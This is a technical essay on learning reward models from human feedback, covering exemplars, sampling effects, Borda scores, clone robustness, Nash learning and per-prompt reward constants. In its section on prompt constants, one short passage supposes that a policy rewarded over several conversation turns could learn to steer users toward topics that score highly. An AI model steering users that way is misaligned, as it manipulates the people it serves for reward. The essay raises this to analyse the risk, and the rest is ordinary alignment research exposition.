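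Even if evaluators do consider everything, log-probability can be a misleading measure of reward, because the same advice can be phrased in many ways. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee et al., 2020) discusses this as the duplicates problem, in which adding a copy of an option changes the predicted choices more than it should. Suppose evaluators recommend talking and complaining equally often, but there are 1,000 ways to phrase the advice to talk and 10 ways to phrase the advice to complain. If the phrasings of each are equally common, each phrasing of the advice to talk has a probability of 0.05%, and each phrasing of the advice to complain has a probability of 5%. The learner would give each phrasing of the advice to complain a reward 4.6 points higher, although evaluators like the two kinds of advice equally.

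A different definition of the reward helps with this. The policy that maximises the penalised objective from the third step of RLHF, with π_ref as the reference model, is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. If we treat exemplars as samples from this policy, each possible response counts in proportion to how likely the reference model was to produce it. Rearranging the formula gives a reward of β · log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)], plus a constant for each prompt. If the reference model also recommends talking and complaining equally often, and divides its probability among the phrasings in the same way, the two kinds of advice now get the same reward.

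Training remains the same if the policy itself represents the reward. The logarithm of the exemplar's probability is still log π_θ(y_e | x), and the reference model affects only how the developer calculates rewards from the trained policy. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) shows that ordinary fine-tuning is a special case of learning an implicit reward and that the reference model's term is a constant, so it doesn't keep the policy close to its starting point.

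The equivalence can fail when the reward is restricted. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, consider three possible answers, a reference model that gives each of them the same probability, and a single exemplar. Ordinary fine-tuning eventually gives the exemplar a probability of 100%. If rewards can only range from 0 to 2β, the learner does best by giving the exemplar the maximum reward and the others zero. The policy then produces the exemplar 79% of the time and each of the other answers about 11% of the time. Such a limit could help when the exemplar's writer overlooked a good answer, because that answer keeps some of its probability.

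### Replacing the sum with samples

A separate reward model can't avoid the sum, because nothing ensures that its scores correspond to probabilities that add up to 1. With λ still at 1, training on an exemplar changes the reward model's parameters in the direction

∇r(x, y_e) − E[∇r(x, y′)]

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to those parameters, and y′ is a response drawn with the probability that the choice model currently gives it. This step raises the exemplar's reward relative to the average reward of the responses that the current model expects. The learner does not need to list every response to estimate that average, since it can generate a few and use those.

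Li and colleagues derive this contrast for a policy penalised for moving away from a reference model. Their learner draws y′ from the policy, and they point out that the resulting objective resembles reward modelling in RLHF, with the exemplar as the chosen response and y′ as the rejected one. Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, also learn a reward by separating exemplars from the policy's own responses.

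The link to comparisons is even closer if the learner replaces the set of all responses with the exemplar and m samples:

L = −log { exp(r(x, y_e)) / [exp(r(x, y_e)) + Σᵢ exp(r(x, yᵢ))] }

With one sample, this is the Bradley-Terry loss for a comparison that the exemplar won. With three samples, it is the loss for choosing the best of four responses, the format that Ziegler and colleagues used. The loss thus treats an exemplar as a set of comparisons, except that the evaluator never saw the losing responses.

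This small set only crudely approximates the full sum, and the result depends on where the samples come from. Guo and colleagues divide each sample's term by the probability of generating it, so that responses the model generates often don't count too heavily. They want the samples to be bad answers, and in one setup they tell the model to be unhelpful. Comparing an exemplar with a deliberately unhelpful answer is safer than comparing it with the model's best attempt, since the exemplar's writer would probably agree that the exemplar is better. But it may teach the reward model less about telling good answers from slightly better ones.

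Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, assume only that the person prefers the demonstration to what the agent does. They don't assume that the person chose from all possible behaviour, because such a large set is hard to handle when the reward is complex. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, assume even less: that the person prefers the demonstration to random behaviour. In their simulated control tasks, this worked better than using other imperfect attempts as the alternatives. For a language model, random behaviour would be meaningless text, and a reward model that can only recognise meaningless text would not help much in choosing between A and C.

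Sampling also changes which of Freedman and colleagues' errors the learner is likely to make. A learner that could sum over all possible responses would assume too many options, as in A2 or B2. A learner that uses a few samples leaves out most of what the writer considered and may include good answers that the writer overlooked, in which case the error can be of class B3. Suppose a hurried evaluator writes "Just talk to them", and the policy generates three thorough answers that the evaluator would have preferred. The exemplar is then the worst response in the set, but training pushes the reward model to score it above the other three. This risk grows as the policy comes to write better than the evaluators do.

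If the samples come from the current policy, some of these mistakes cancel out. An answer that evaluators often write appears among both the exemplars and the samples, and the two effects on its reward balance once the policy produces it as often as the evaluators do. However, an answer that evaluators would like but never write appears only among the samples, so training keeps lowering its reward.

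### What a writer could have written

Evaluators may fail to write their favourite response for different reasons. An evaluator with two minutes per prompt can only write answers that take two minutes or less, and a learner that ignores the time limit may infer that people like short answers. An evaluator who can't program well may know what they want from the code but be unable to write it. Or the answer may not have occurred to them, as with the complaint to the city.

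The simplest way to allow for this is to lower λ for exemplars, which the model permits because each type of feedback can have its own λ. The learner then gives each exemplar less weight. However, a lower λ represents random mistakes, in which the evaluator sometimes writes a better answer and sometimes a worse one. Time limits and gaps in knowledge push many evaluators in the same direction, so their mistakes don't average out as the number of exemplars grows. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues more generally that accurate inferences about people's preferences require richer models of their limited rationality.

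The learner could instead try to model the choice set itself, for example by leaving out responses that are too long to write in the available time. Length is easy to measure, but nobody can list the ideas that a particular person failed to have, so developers would probably do better to ask the person. Freedman and colleagues suggest that a learner could look for unlikely combinations of feedback and choice set and check them with the person. For a language model, developers might show the evaluator their own exemplar next to a different kind of answer from the policy. If the evaluator prefers the policy's answer, the learner should not have counted it as rejected. If they prefer their own, the learner has a direct comparison to support its assumption.

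### Edited responses

In their survey of earlier work, Jeon and colleagues describe two ways to interpret an edit. It can be treated as an improvement, where the person chose between the original and the edited version, or as a correction, where the person chose from all the changes they could have made. A developer could also treat the edited response as an exemplar, chosen from all possible responses.

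Suppose there are four possible answers to the question about the dog:

- A: Talk to the neighbour.
- A′: Log the barking for a week, then talk to the neighbour.
- A″: Talk to the neighbour and offer to help train the dog.
- C: Log the noise and complain to the city.

The evaluator sees A and edits it into A′. The four answers can be ranked in 24 ways. If the edit shows only that A′ is better than A, 12 rankings remain possible. If the evaluator could also have edited A into A″, then A′ is the best of those three, and eight remain. If the evaluator chose from all four answers, A′ is the best of the four, and six remain. But the evaluator might have liked C most and still not switched to it, because they saw no reason to replace advice about talking with advice about complaining. That preference is consistent with the first two interpretations but not the third.

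The improvement interpretation is usually the safest, because the evaluator had both versions in front of them. Larian and colleagues use it, and so do Metz and colleagues, who train on each correction as a comparison between the original and the corrected version. But it leaves out the fact that an evaluator who adds a week of logging could as easily have added something else. To use this information, the learner would have to estimate which edits the evaluator could easily have made. That is still guesswork, but it is easier than estimating everything a person could have written from scratch, because the original response is known and most edits are small.

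The decision to edit may be informative too. Jeon and colleagues point out that a person who can give several types of feedback also chooses which type to give, which they call a meta-choice. If evaluators can accept a response, edit it or write a new one, an evaluator who writes a new one probably thinks no small change would have been enough. That inference is justified only if all three options were really available. Also, an evaluator with a quota to meet may accept a response just because accepting is fastest.

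## How the responses sampled for comparison shape the learned reward

A comparison set lists the options an evaluator considered, so the learner does not have to infer them. But the developer still chooses which responses go into the sets, and this choice can determine which response gets the highest reward, even if the developer collects unlimited comparisons and evaluators always pick the answer they like better.

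The responses sampled for comparison affect the learned reward because evaluators disagree. If a single Bradley-Terry model described everyone's choices, training on enough comparisons would recover the same reward differences however the developer sampled the responses. When people want different things, usually no set of rewards fits every comparison. Training then fits some pairs at the expense of others, and pairs that come up often count for more. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) proves that in such cases the best-fitting reward depends on the distribution from which the developer samples the responses.

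### Rewards and Borda scores

Consider one prompt with a fixed list of responses. For each comparison, the developer draws two responses independently from the sampling distribution D and shows them to a random evaluator. Let P(y ≻ z) be the probability that this evaluator prefers y to z. The Borda score of a response y is

Borda(y) = Σ D(z) · P(y ≻ z)

where the sum runs over every response z on the list, and comparing y with itself counts as one half. The score is the chance that y beats a response drawn at random from D. It takes its name from Jean-Charles de Borda, who introduced a closely related voting rule in the eighteenth century.

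In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that Bradley-Terry training gives one response a higher reward than another exactly when its Borda score is higher. They assume that the developer samples all pairs equally often, but Halpern and colleagues prove the result for any sampling distribution. Both proofs assume unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each response any score regardless of the others.

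With unlimited data, the Bradley-Terry loss becomes

L(r) = −Σ D(y) · D(z) · P(y ≻ z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z))

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of responses. At the minimum, changing any single reward slightly makes no difference to the loss, so the derivative with respect to each reward is zero. For the reward of y, the derivative is

D(y) · Σ D(z) · [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z)]

Setting this to zero and rearranging gives

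Borda(y) = Σ D(z) · σ(r(y) − r(z))

The right-hand side is the Borda score that the reward model predicts for y. It is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so a response with a higher Borda score always has a higher reward. The rewards have to match each response's average success against the sampled responses, but they can be wrong about any particular pair. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to Ernst Zermelo's work on tournament results.

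Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that, if evaluators always choose the answer they like better, the Borda score of y is an average percentile: the share of sampled responses that each person likes less than y, averaged across people. The score ignores how strongly they prefer y. In one of their examples, most users of a chatbot that gives college admissions advice come from high-income families and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. The low-income minority needs this information badly, but the reward model still learns to favour leaving it out.

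### How an unpopular answer can change the winner

Suppose there are three answers to the question about the barking dog: A (talk to the neighbour), B (leave a friendly note) and C (log the noise and complain to the city). Sixty per cent of people rank them A, B, C. The other 40% want to avoid talking face to face and rank them B, C, A. Everyone therefore prefers B to C, and 60% prefer A to both B and C.

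If the developer samples only A and B, equally often, A's Borda score is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.55 and B's is 0.45, so A gets the higher reward. If the developer adds C and samples all three equally often, A scores (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6)/3 = 0.567 and B scores (0.4 + 0.5 + 1)/3 = 0.633. B now gets the higher reward, even though no evaluator has changed their mind about A and B or ranks C first.

C has this effect because B always beats it, while A beats it only 60% of the time. If C makes up a share c of the samples, A's score minus B's is 0.1 − 0.5c, so B scores higher than A once C makes up more than a fifth of the samples. In the table below, A and B split the remaining samples equally.

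| C's share of the samples | A's Borda score | B's Borda score | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.55 | 0.45 | A |
| 10% | 0.555 | 0.505 | A |
| 20% | 0.56 | 0.56 | Tie |
| 33% | 0.567 | 0.633 | B |
| 80% | 0.59 | 0.89 | B |

Without C, A's reward is 0.41 higher than B's, which correctly predicts that 60% of people prefer A. With all three answers sampled equally, B's reward is 0.31 higher than A's, which predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, when only 40% do. Reinforcement learning can turn this modest error into a large change in behaviour. If the starting model gives A and B equally often, and the penalty for moving away from that model has a weight β of 0.1, the best policy gives A 58 times as often as B without C, but B 21 times as often as A with C.

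Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, found this reversal in a language model, Gemma 2 2B. They trained it to name a favourite colour using 2,048 simulated comparisons. The simulated population had the same preferences as in the example, with blue, red and green in place of A, B and C. With only blue and red in the data, the RLHF policy almost always answered blue. With green added, it almost always answered red. The experiment confirms the mechanism, but because the evaluators and their preferences were artificial, it does not show how often the reversal matters in practice.

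It is not obvious that A should win. Everyone ranks B first or second, while 40% of people rank A last. Evaluators who see only A and B cannot express this, but comparisons with C reveal it. According to Halpern and colleagues, the Borda score generally favours broadly acceptable answers over those that a narrow majority likes best, and critics object that this rewards blandness. Either answer can be defended, but C's share of the samples is a poor reason for choosing between them.

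The developer could also ask many evaluators about each pair and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues note that training then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. In the example, A wins both of its contests and gets the highest reward whatever C's share. But the majority choices don't record that B beat C unanimously, while A won its contests by 60 to 40.

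### Approximate clones

Developers rarely set the share of each kind of answer directly. They usually sample responses from a language model, which tends to produce a few kinds of answer, each in many wordings that are approximate clones of one another. If the model produces one version of A, one of B and eight of C, then C makes up 80% of the samples, although evaluators are still choosing among three pieces of advice. Developers can easily merge exact copies, but clones that change a few words or reorder the points are harder to detect.

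Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, define what it means for training to be robust to such copies. When we add a response very similar to one already in the data, the two should get nearly the same reward, and the rewards of all the existing responses should barely change. More precisely, for any tolerance δ there must be a distance ε such that adding a response within ε of an existing one keeps all these differences below δ.

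Standard RLHF fails this test even when the added response is an exact copy of an existing one. Procaccia and colleagues give a counterexample with three responses, X, Y and Z. Evaluators prefer X to Y 64% of the time, Y to Z 64% of the time, and Z to X 55% of the time. With equal sampling, X has the highest Borda score, 0.53, and Y has 0.50. Adding a copy of Z raises Y's score to 0.53 and lowers X's to 0.51, so Y gets the highest reward instead of X.

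Their remedy is to give less weight to responses that have many close neighbours. It relies on an embedding, which represents each text as a point in space so that similar texts are close together. The weight w(y) is the share of the space that is closer to y than to any other sampled response. Training then minimises

L(r) = −Σ w(y) · w(z) · P(y ≻ z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z)) + (γ/2) · Σ w(y) · r(y)²

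where the last term, with a small positive γ, keeps the rewards from growing without limit.

Suppose the space is a square with responses at three of its corners, weighted 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If we add a fourth response very close to the third, the first two weights fall slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The third response and its near-copy have a combined weight of 0.42, up from 0.375 for the third alone. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted loss is robust to approximate clones, provided that evaluators' rewards change gradually across the space.

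Procaccia and colleagues also tested the method on answers to the prompt "Describe Paris". GPT-4o mini wrote the answers and simulated three types of evaluator, who valued food, art and romance to different degrees. Standard training gave answers about romance the highest average reward, but after the researchers added near-copies to the data, answers about art came first. With the weighted loss, the average rewards stayed roughly the same. The researchers built this case to show the problem and say it does not indicate how common such clones are in practice.

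### What to count as all possible responses

Procaccia and colleagues show that the weighted loss also approximates the loss for a dataset containing every possible response, with each unsampled response treated like its nearest sampled neighbour. This seems to give comparison sets the main advantage of exemplars, a reward that takes all possible responses into account. However, a Borda score is an average, so including all possible responses still requires deciding how much each one counts.

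The weighted loss gives equal weight to equal volumes of the embedding space. In the sample with one version of A, one of B and eight of C, C's weight falls from 80% to a third if the three pieces of advice fill equal volumes. B still gets the highest reward, because C's weight is more than a fifth. If C fills only a tenth of the space, A gets it instead. The number of paraphrases no longer matters, but the winner now depends on the embedding, the measure of distance and the boundaries of the space. In the Paris study, the space was a unit cube with as many dimensions as the embedding, and most of its points probably don't correspond to anything a person would write. Other choices of space gave similar results, but for only one prompt.

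Other weightings have problems too. If every string of words counted equally, nearly all the responses in the average would be gibberish, so every sensible answer would have a Borda score close to 1. If responses count in proportion to how often a language model produces them, the result depends on what that model tends to produce. If they count in proportion to how often people would write them, C gets no weight in the example because nobody would write it, and this hides the fact that 40% of people put A last.

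Exemplars do not depend on how often anyone samples C, but they also lack the information that comparisons with C provide. If people write their favourite answer, 60% write A and 40% write B. Under the choice model from the previous section, with λ = 1 and one wording for each answer, A's reward is log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 higher than B's, the same difference that the learner finds when evaluators compare only A and B.

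### Dropping the single score

Some methods avoid this dependence by not giving each response a score. They work directly with the margins M(y, z) = P(y ≻ z) − P(z ≻ y), which show by how much the population prefers one response to another. A lottery is a probability distribution over responses. A maximal lottery is one that no other lottery beats on average, so that for every lottery q,

Σ p(y) · q(z) · M(y, z) ≥ 0

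where p is the maximal lottery and the sum runs over all pairs. We can think of this as a game in which two players each pick a response and the one with the more popular response wins. A maximal lottery is the best strategy for a player who does not know what the opponent will pick.

If one response beats every other by a majority, the lottery always selects it. In the dog example this response is A, with or without C. Similarly, in the colour experiment, Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B with a method that approximates maximal lotteries, and the model almost always answered blue, whether or not green was in the data.

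Maximal lotteries also handle majority cycles, in which each response loses to another. In the counterexample with X, Y and Z, most people prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. The maximal lottery gives X and Z 42% each and Y 15%. If we add an exact copy of Z, it and Z share the 42%, and the other probabilities stay the same. Maura-Rivero and colleagues also tested an evenly balanced cycle of three colours. Their method produced each colour about a third of the time, while standard RLHF converged on an arbitrary one.

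Open-ended prompts have too many possible responses for this game to be solved exactly. Nash learning from human feedback (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) trains a policy to approximate the solution, a Nash equilibrium, which is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. The method first trains a preference model, which takes a prompt with two responses and predicts how likely a random person is to prefer the first. The policy then generates one response and an opponent generates another, and the policy's reward is the predicted chance that its response is preferred. In one version, the opponent is a mixture of the current policy and the model it started from.

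Munos and colleagues argue that a preference model depends much less on the sampling distribution than a reward model does. A reward model implicitly compares each response with the responses in its training data, whereas a preference model takes both responses as input and estimates which one evaluators would prefer. With unlimited data, adding comparisons of response B with response C would not change the preference model's estimate for responses A and B. With limited data, the model still has to extrapolate to pairs unlike those it was trained on.

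Halpern and colleagues point out that approximate clones can still change a maximal lottery, however close the copies are. Suppose 50.1% of people prefer A to B, so the lottery always picks A. We then add B′, a slightly better wording of the note, which 50.1% of people prefer to A and 50.1% prefer to B. The lottery now always picks B′. Because the population was almost evenly divided, a tiny improvement in wording changes the advice from talking to writing.

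These methods also cannot make up for leaving an answer out of the comparisons. If none of the sampled responses mentions the city's free mediation service, a maximal lottery over them cannot select one that does. A policy trained with Nash learning might produce such a response, but the preference model would have to extrapolate from other comparisons to predict how people would judge it.

### What the sampling can cost in welfare

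If the 40% who put A last care far more about avoiding A than the majority cares about getting it, people would be better off on average with B. But the share of evaluators who choose each answer does not show how much they care. Procaccia and colleagues illustrate this with pairs of populations like these. In the first, everyone gives response X a reward 0.69 higher than response Y. In the second, half the people give X a reward 6.9 higher than Y, and half give it a reward 0.69 lower. Bradley-Terry evaluators choose X two thirds of the time in both populations, but its average advantage is 0.69 in the first and 3.1 in the second.

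Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much average utility a developer can lose for this reason. They assume each person's utility for a response lies between 0 and 1, and that people choose according to their own Bradley-Terry model with reliability λ. The distortion of a training method is the worst-case ratio of the best available policy's average utility to that of the policy the method learns. A distortion of 2 means people could end up with half the average utility the best policy would have given them.

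If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(λ/2) · (1 + e^(−λ)) / (1 − e^(−λ))

for every population and every number of responses. Gölz and colleagues suggest setting λ to about 4.6, so that a person choosing between the best possible response and the worst possible one makes a mistake 1% of the time. The bound is then about 2.34. Nash learning reaches it however the developer samples the pairs, provided that every pair has some chance of appearing. For standard RLHF, the guarantee depends heavily on the sampling.

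| How the developer samples pairs | RLHF | Nash learning |
|---|---|---|
| Independent draws, with no limit on how far the policy can move from its starting point | At most 5.5 when λ is 4.6; at least about λ when λ is large | 2.34 when λ is 4.6 |
| Independent draws, with a limit, from a distribution unlike the starting model's | Can grow exponentially with λ | Same |
| Independent draws, with a limit, from the starting model itself | No known upper bound | Same |
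| The choice of one response affects which response it is paired with | Can be arbitrarily large | Same |

The exponential loss can arise when most of the sampled responses are ones the policy can hardly produce. Gölz and colleagues prove this with three abstract responses, but their construction also fits a realistic situation. Suppose a stronger model wrote 98% of the sampled responses, all thorough answers. The model in training almost never writes such an answer, and instead produces either a brief, sensible answer or a joke. For 95% of people, the thorough answer has utility 1, the brief one 0.2 and the joke 0. For the other 5%, the joke has utility 1 and the other two have utility 0.

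With λ at 4.6, the joke beats the thorough answer 5.9% of the time, because a few people love the joke, while the brief answer beats the thorough answer 4.8% of the time. Nearly all the comparisons involve the thorough answer, so the joke gets a higher reward than the brief answer. The policy can't move far enough to switch to the thorough answer, so it learns to joke. The joke's average utility is 0.05, compared with 0.19 for the brief answer. In direct comparisons, 68% of people would prefer the brief answer to the joke, but these comparisons were too rare to change which of the two got the higher reward.

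This is a reason to sample responses from the model that the developer is about to train, but Gölz and colleagues leave open how large RLHF's distortion can be in that case.

In the last row of the table, the two responses in a pair are not independent draws from the same distribution. Llama 3's annotators, for example, compared responses from two different models. A response can then receive a high reward because it was mostly compared with weak responses. Gölz and colleagues prove that some ways of choosing pairs make RLHF's distortion arbitrarily large, but they don't prove this for the ways developers actually use.

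Nash learning's guarantee holds in the limit of unlimited data, which is hard to approach when some responses are rare. If two responses each make up 1% of the samples, evaluators compare them only once in 5,000 draws on average. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, analyse a way to choose pairs that needs fewer comparisons. The learner draws one response from its current policy and the other uniformly from the rest of the list. With m responses, their bound on the number of comparisons needed is proportional to m − 1, instead of m(m − 1)/2 when the learner samples all pairs equally often. For 100 responses, these factors are 99 and 4,950.

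Brodkey and colleagues' method also lets the policy give different answers to different groups of users. Ordinary Nash learning guarantees good average utility for the whole population, but a minority could still do badly. Their method extends the guarantee to every group the developer specifies in advance, even if the groups overlap. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees and one simulated comparison per person, the average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning.

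Developers could also learn more by collecting several comparisons from each person and recording who made them. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under certain assumptions about people's preferences, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types of people in the population. Developers could then estimate average utility, or give more weight to the people who are worst off.

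All of these guarantees concern a single prompt and assume that the learner can fit each response, or each pair, separately. Real reward models use the same parameters for every response and every prompt. Halpern and colleagues report that when responses share parameters, a reward model that adds up weighted features can score one response above another even though every evaluator prefers the other, so even the most basic guarantee can fail.

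## What comparisons within one prompt reveal about other prompts

Suppose evaluators compare two answers to the question about the barking dog and prefer A (talk to the neighbour) to D (buy earplugs). They also compare two responses to a request for a pancake recipe and prefer P, which lists the quantities, to Q, which leaves them out. These comparisons don't show whether A is a better response than P, or whether Q is good enough to use. The reward model still puts all four responses on one scale, because it returns a number for any prompt-response pair.

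### A constant for every prompt

Take any reward function r and add a number c(x) that depends only on the prompt:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that evaluators prefer y₁ to y₂ is then

σ(r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂)) = σ(r(x, y₁) + c(x) − r(x, y₂) − c(x)) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

The constant cancels in any comparison within a prompt, so r′ fits every comparison exactly as well as r, even if the constant is 5 for the dog prompt and −20 for the pancake prompt. More data of the same kind would not distinguish the two, and Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) therefore call the Bradley-Terry model underdetermined in *Helping or Herding?*. Exemplars don't help either, because they are modeled as choices among all possible responses, and the constant cancels in that formula too.

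This is harmless when the developer uses the rewards to train a policy. On each prompt, the policy's expected reward rises by c(x) whatever it answers, so the best policy stays the same. The highest-scoring of several responses to one prompt also stays the same. Some training methods, such as Nemotron-Cascade's, remove the constant by comparing each response's reward with the average for its prompt.

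The cancellation assumes that the policy doesn't influence which prompts it gets. In a long conversation, each response affects what the user writes next. If the developer rewards the policy for its total score over several turns, the policy could learn to steer users toward topics with a high c(x).

### Using scores from different prompts together

The constant matters when a developer compares scores across prompts. Suppose a reward model gives A a score of 3, D 1, P 2 and Q 0, and the developer keeps the two highest-scoring responses, A and P, for further training. If a second reward model adds 4 to both pancake scores, the developer keeps P and Q instead, including the recipe without quantities, although both models predict the same result for every comparison that evaluators made. A fixed threshold has the same problem. If a service shows only responses that score above 2.5, it blocks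 both recipes under the first reward model and shows both under the second.

Eisenstein and colleagues had to deal with this when they combined several reward models into an ensemble. An ensemble is meant to be cautious: if one model wrongly gives a bad response a high score, the minimum or median of all the scores should still be low. But if one model has a much lower constant than the others on some prompt, the minimum is always that model's score, and the other models have no effect. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore add a penalty to the training loss:

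η · E[(r(x, y_c) + r(x, y_r))²]

Here y_c is the chosen response, y_r is the rejected one, and η is a small positive number. The penalty pulls the average reward of each pair toward zero, so different reward models end up with similar constants. This makes rewards comparable across models but not across prompts, because the penalty pulls a pair of excellent responses and a pair of terrible ones toward the same average.

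In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) measured how much the constants matter when developers filter data. They used 378 prompts from the HelpSteer dataset, each with four responses that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. They scored the responses with six reward models and kept the top 30% (454 responses) for each model. The kept responses had an average human rating between 3.20 and 3.33, depending on the model, compared with 2.83 for a random selection.

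The researchers then changed only the constant added to each prompt's scores. For each prompt, they had the reward model score twelve other responses and subtracted the average of those scores from the scores of the original four. Every ranking within a prompt stayed the same, but 23% to 50% of the kept responses changed, and the average rating of the kept responses fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

The original constants were therefore useful, which is surprising for the three reward models trained on pairwise preferences. The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't reward a model for giving higher scores to prompts with better responses, yet these three models did 0.15 to 0.33 points worse without the constants. They must have learned indirectly which prompts have better responses, probably because one network scores all the prompts. The result may not hold for every dataset. About a quarter of the variation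 in HelpSteer's ratings is between prompts, and removing the constants might do no harm in a dataset where all prompts have equally good responses.

### How preferences carry over to a new prompt

Comparisons on one prompt can affect the scores on other prompts only because the reward model uses the same features and parameters for every prompt. If the model were a table with a separate entry for each prompt-response pair, comparisons about the dog would change only the entries for the dog, and would not affect the scores for a question about a noisy colleague.

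This is easiest to see in Dai and Fleisig's model, where the reward is a weighted sum of features, r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y), with features φ and weights θ. The predicted chance of preferring y₁ to y₂ is

σ(θ · [φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂)])

Only features that differ between the two responses affect the prediction. A feature such as "the prompt is about neighbours" has the same value for both responses, so it cancels out, and its weight can be anything. The constants c(x) are made up of such features.

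Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, use a standard statistical measure of how much a set of comparisons reveals about the weights, called Fisher information. For this model it is

I = Σ (φ₁ − φ₂)(φ₁ − φ₂)ᵀ · p(1 − p)

where the sum runs over all comparisons, φ₁ and φ₂ are the features of the two options, and p is the chance that evaluators prefer the first. If a feature never differs within a comparison, the data contain no information about its weight. The same applies to a feature that could have differed but never did, for example if no comparison set included an answer that recommends talking first.

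Even a weight that the learner has estimated precisely may be wrong for another prompt. People may like the advice to talk to a neighbour about a dog, but not if the neighbour has threatened them. The reward model needs a feature for the combination of this advice and a threat, and comparisons in which that feature makes a difference. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, builds such cases from four responses in different styles. For each response, a language model writes a realistic prompt that favours it without naming its style. A reward model that has only learned to favour one style will choose the wrong response for most of these prompts.

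### How shared weights can override a unanimous preference

Shared weights can also make a reward model score one response above another that every evaluator prefers. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, prove that this can happen with Bradley-Terry training on fixed features, even if everyone ranks all the responses and there is no noise.

This example uses their construction with specific numbers. Six answers about the dog differ in how firm and how detailed they are. Sixty per cent of people like firm answers and like detail even more, so their weights are 1 for firmness and 4 for detail. The other 40% like gentle answers and don't care about detail, so their weights are −1 and 0. The last column gives the rewards from Bradley-Terry training on everyone's comparisons of all 15 pairs.

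| Answer | Firmness | Detail | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 2 | 1 | 6 | −2 | 0.53 |
| U′ | 1.9 | 1 | 5.9 | −1.9 | 0.51 |
| V | 1 | 1 | 5 | −1 | 0.31 |
| V′ | 0.9 | 1 | 4.9 | −0.9 | 0.29 |
| W | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| W′ | −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.02 |

Everyone prefers W′ to W. The majority likes its extra detail, and the minority likes that it is gentler. But the learned weights are 0.22 for firmness and 0.09 for detail, so W′ gets a lower reward for being slightly less firm, despite an even smaller gain in detail. The weights come mostly from the other 14 pairs, on which people split 60 to 40. The unanimous comparison has little influence because W and W′ have nearly the same features, so any moderate weights would give them nearly the same reward.

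A reward model that could score each answer separately would rank W′ above W, since W′ has the higher Borda score. Requiring answers to share weights causes the mistake, but also lets the model score answers that nobody has compared. Replacing individual votes with majority votes does not solve the problem. Ge and colleagues prove that every rule that uses only the majority's choice on each pair, and must return a weighted sum of features, sometimes violates a unanimous preference. They also construct a rule that always respects unanimous preferences among the candidates it ranks. It places a candidate above any other that everyone likes less, then fills the ranking from the top with the candidates that win the most majority contests, as far as some set of weights allows.

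Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical. Real reward models also learn their features, so training could move W and W′ further apart, and the theorem does not show how often a large network makes this mistake. Dai and Fleisig propose a version of unanimity for RLHF that ignores preferences below a chosen margin, so the error in the table might not violate it. But it also covers responses and people outside the training data, and in that respect it is harder to satisfy.

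### The case for comparing responses to different prompts

A developer could instead ask evaluators to compare A with P directly. Christiano and colleagues did something similar in 2017 when they showed contractors clips that began from different states. The formula for such a cross-prompt comparison is

P((x₁, y₁) preferred to (x₂, y₂)) = σ(r(x₁, y₁) − r(x₂, y₂))

Adding c(x) to the rewards now changes the difference by c(x₁) − c(x₂), so the constants no longer cancel. If enough comparisons link the prompts, only one constant, shared by all prompts, remains undetermined.

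Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, recommend cross-prompt comparisons for another reason: they expect evaluators to make fewer mistakes. They assume an evaluator picks the higher-reward response with probability σ(β · |Δr|), where Δr is the difference in reward and β is the evaluator's precision. Under this assumption, evaluators do little better than chance when two responses are almost equally good.

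Suppose the rewards of a model's responses to one prompt follow a normal distribution with variance s². The share of correct labels then depends only on β²s². It is about 67.5% when β²s² is 1, 72.5% at 2, 77.8% at 4 and 84.3% at 10. A developer can therefore get more accurate labels by finding better evaluators (higher β) or by showing them responses that differ more in quality (higher s). Sun and colleagues prove that picking the two responses from different prompts never lowers the expected accuracy and usually raises it. Their proof covers symmetric distributions with a single peak, including the normal, provided that accuracy keeps rising, but more slowly, as the gap in reward grows.

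Suppose β and s² are both 1 for every prompt, and the average reward varies between prompts with variance 3. The difference in reward then has variance 2 for two responses to the same prompt and variance 8 for two responses to different prompts. Accuracy rises from 67.5% to 77.8% entirely because of the differences between prompts, since the responses to each prompt vary exactly as much as before.

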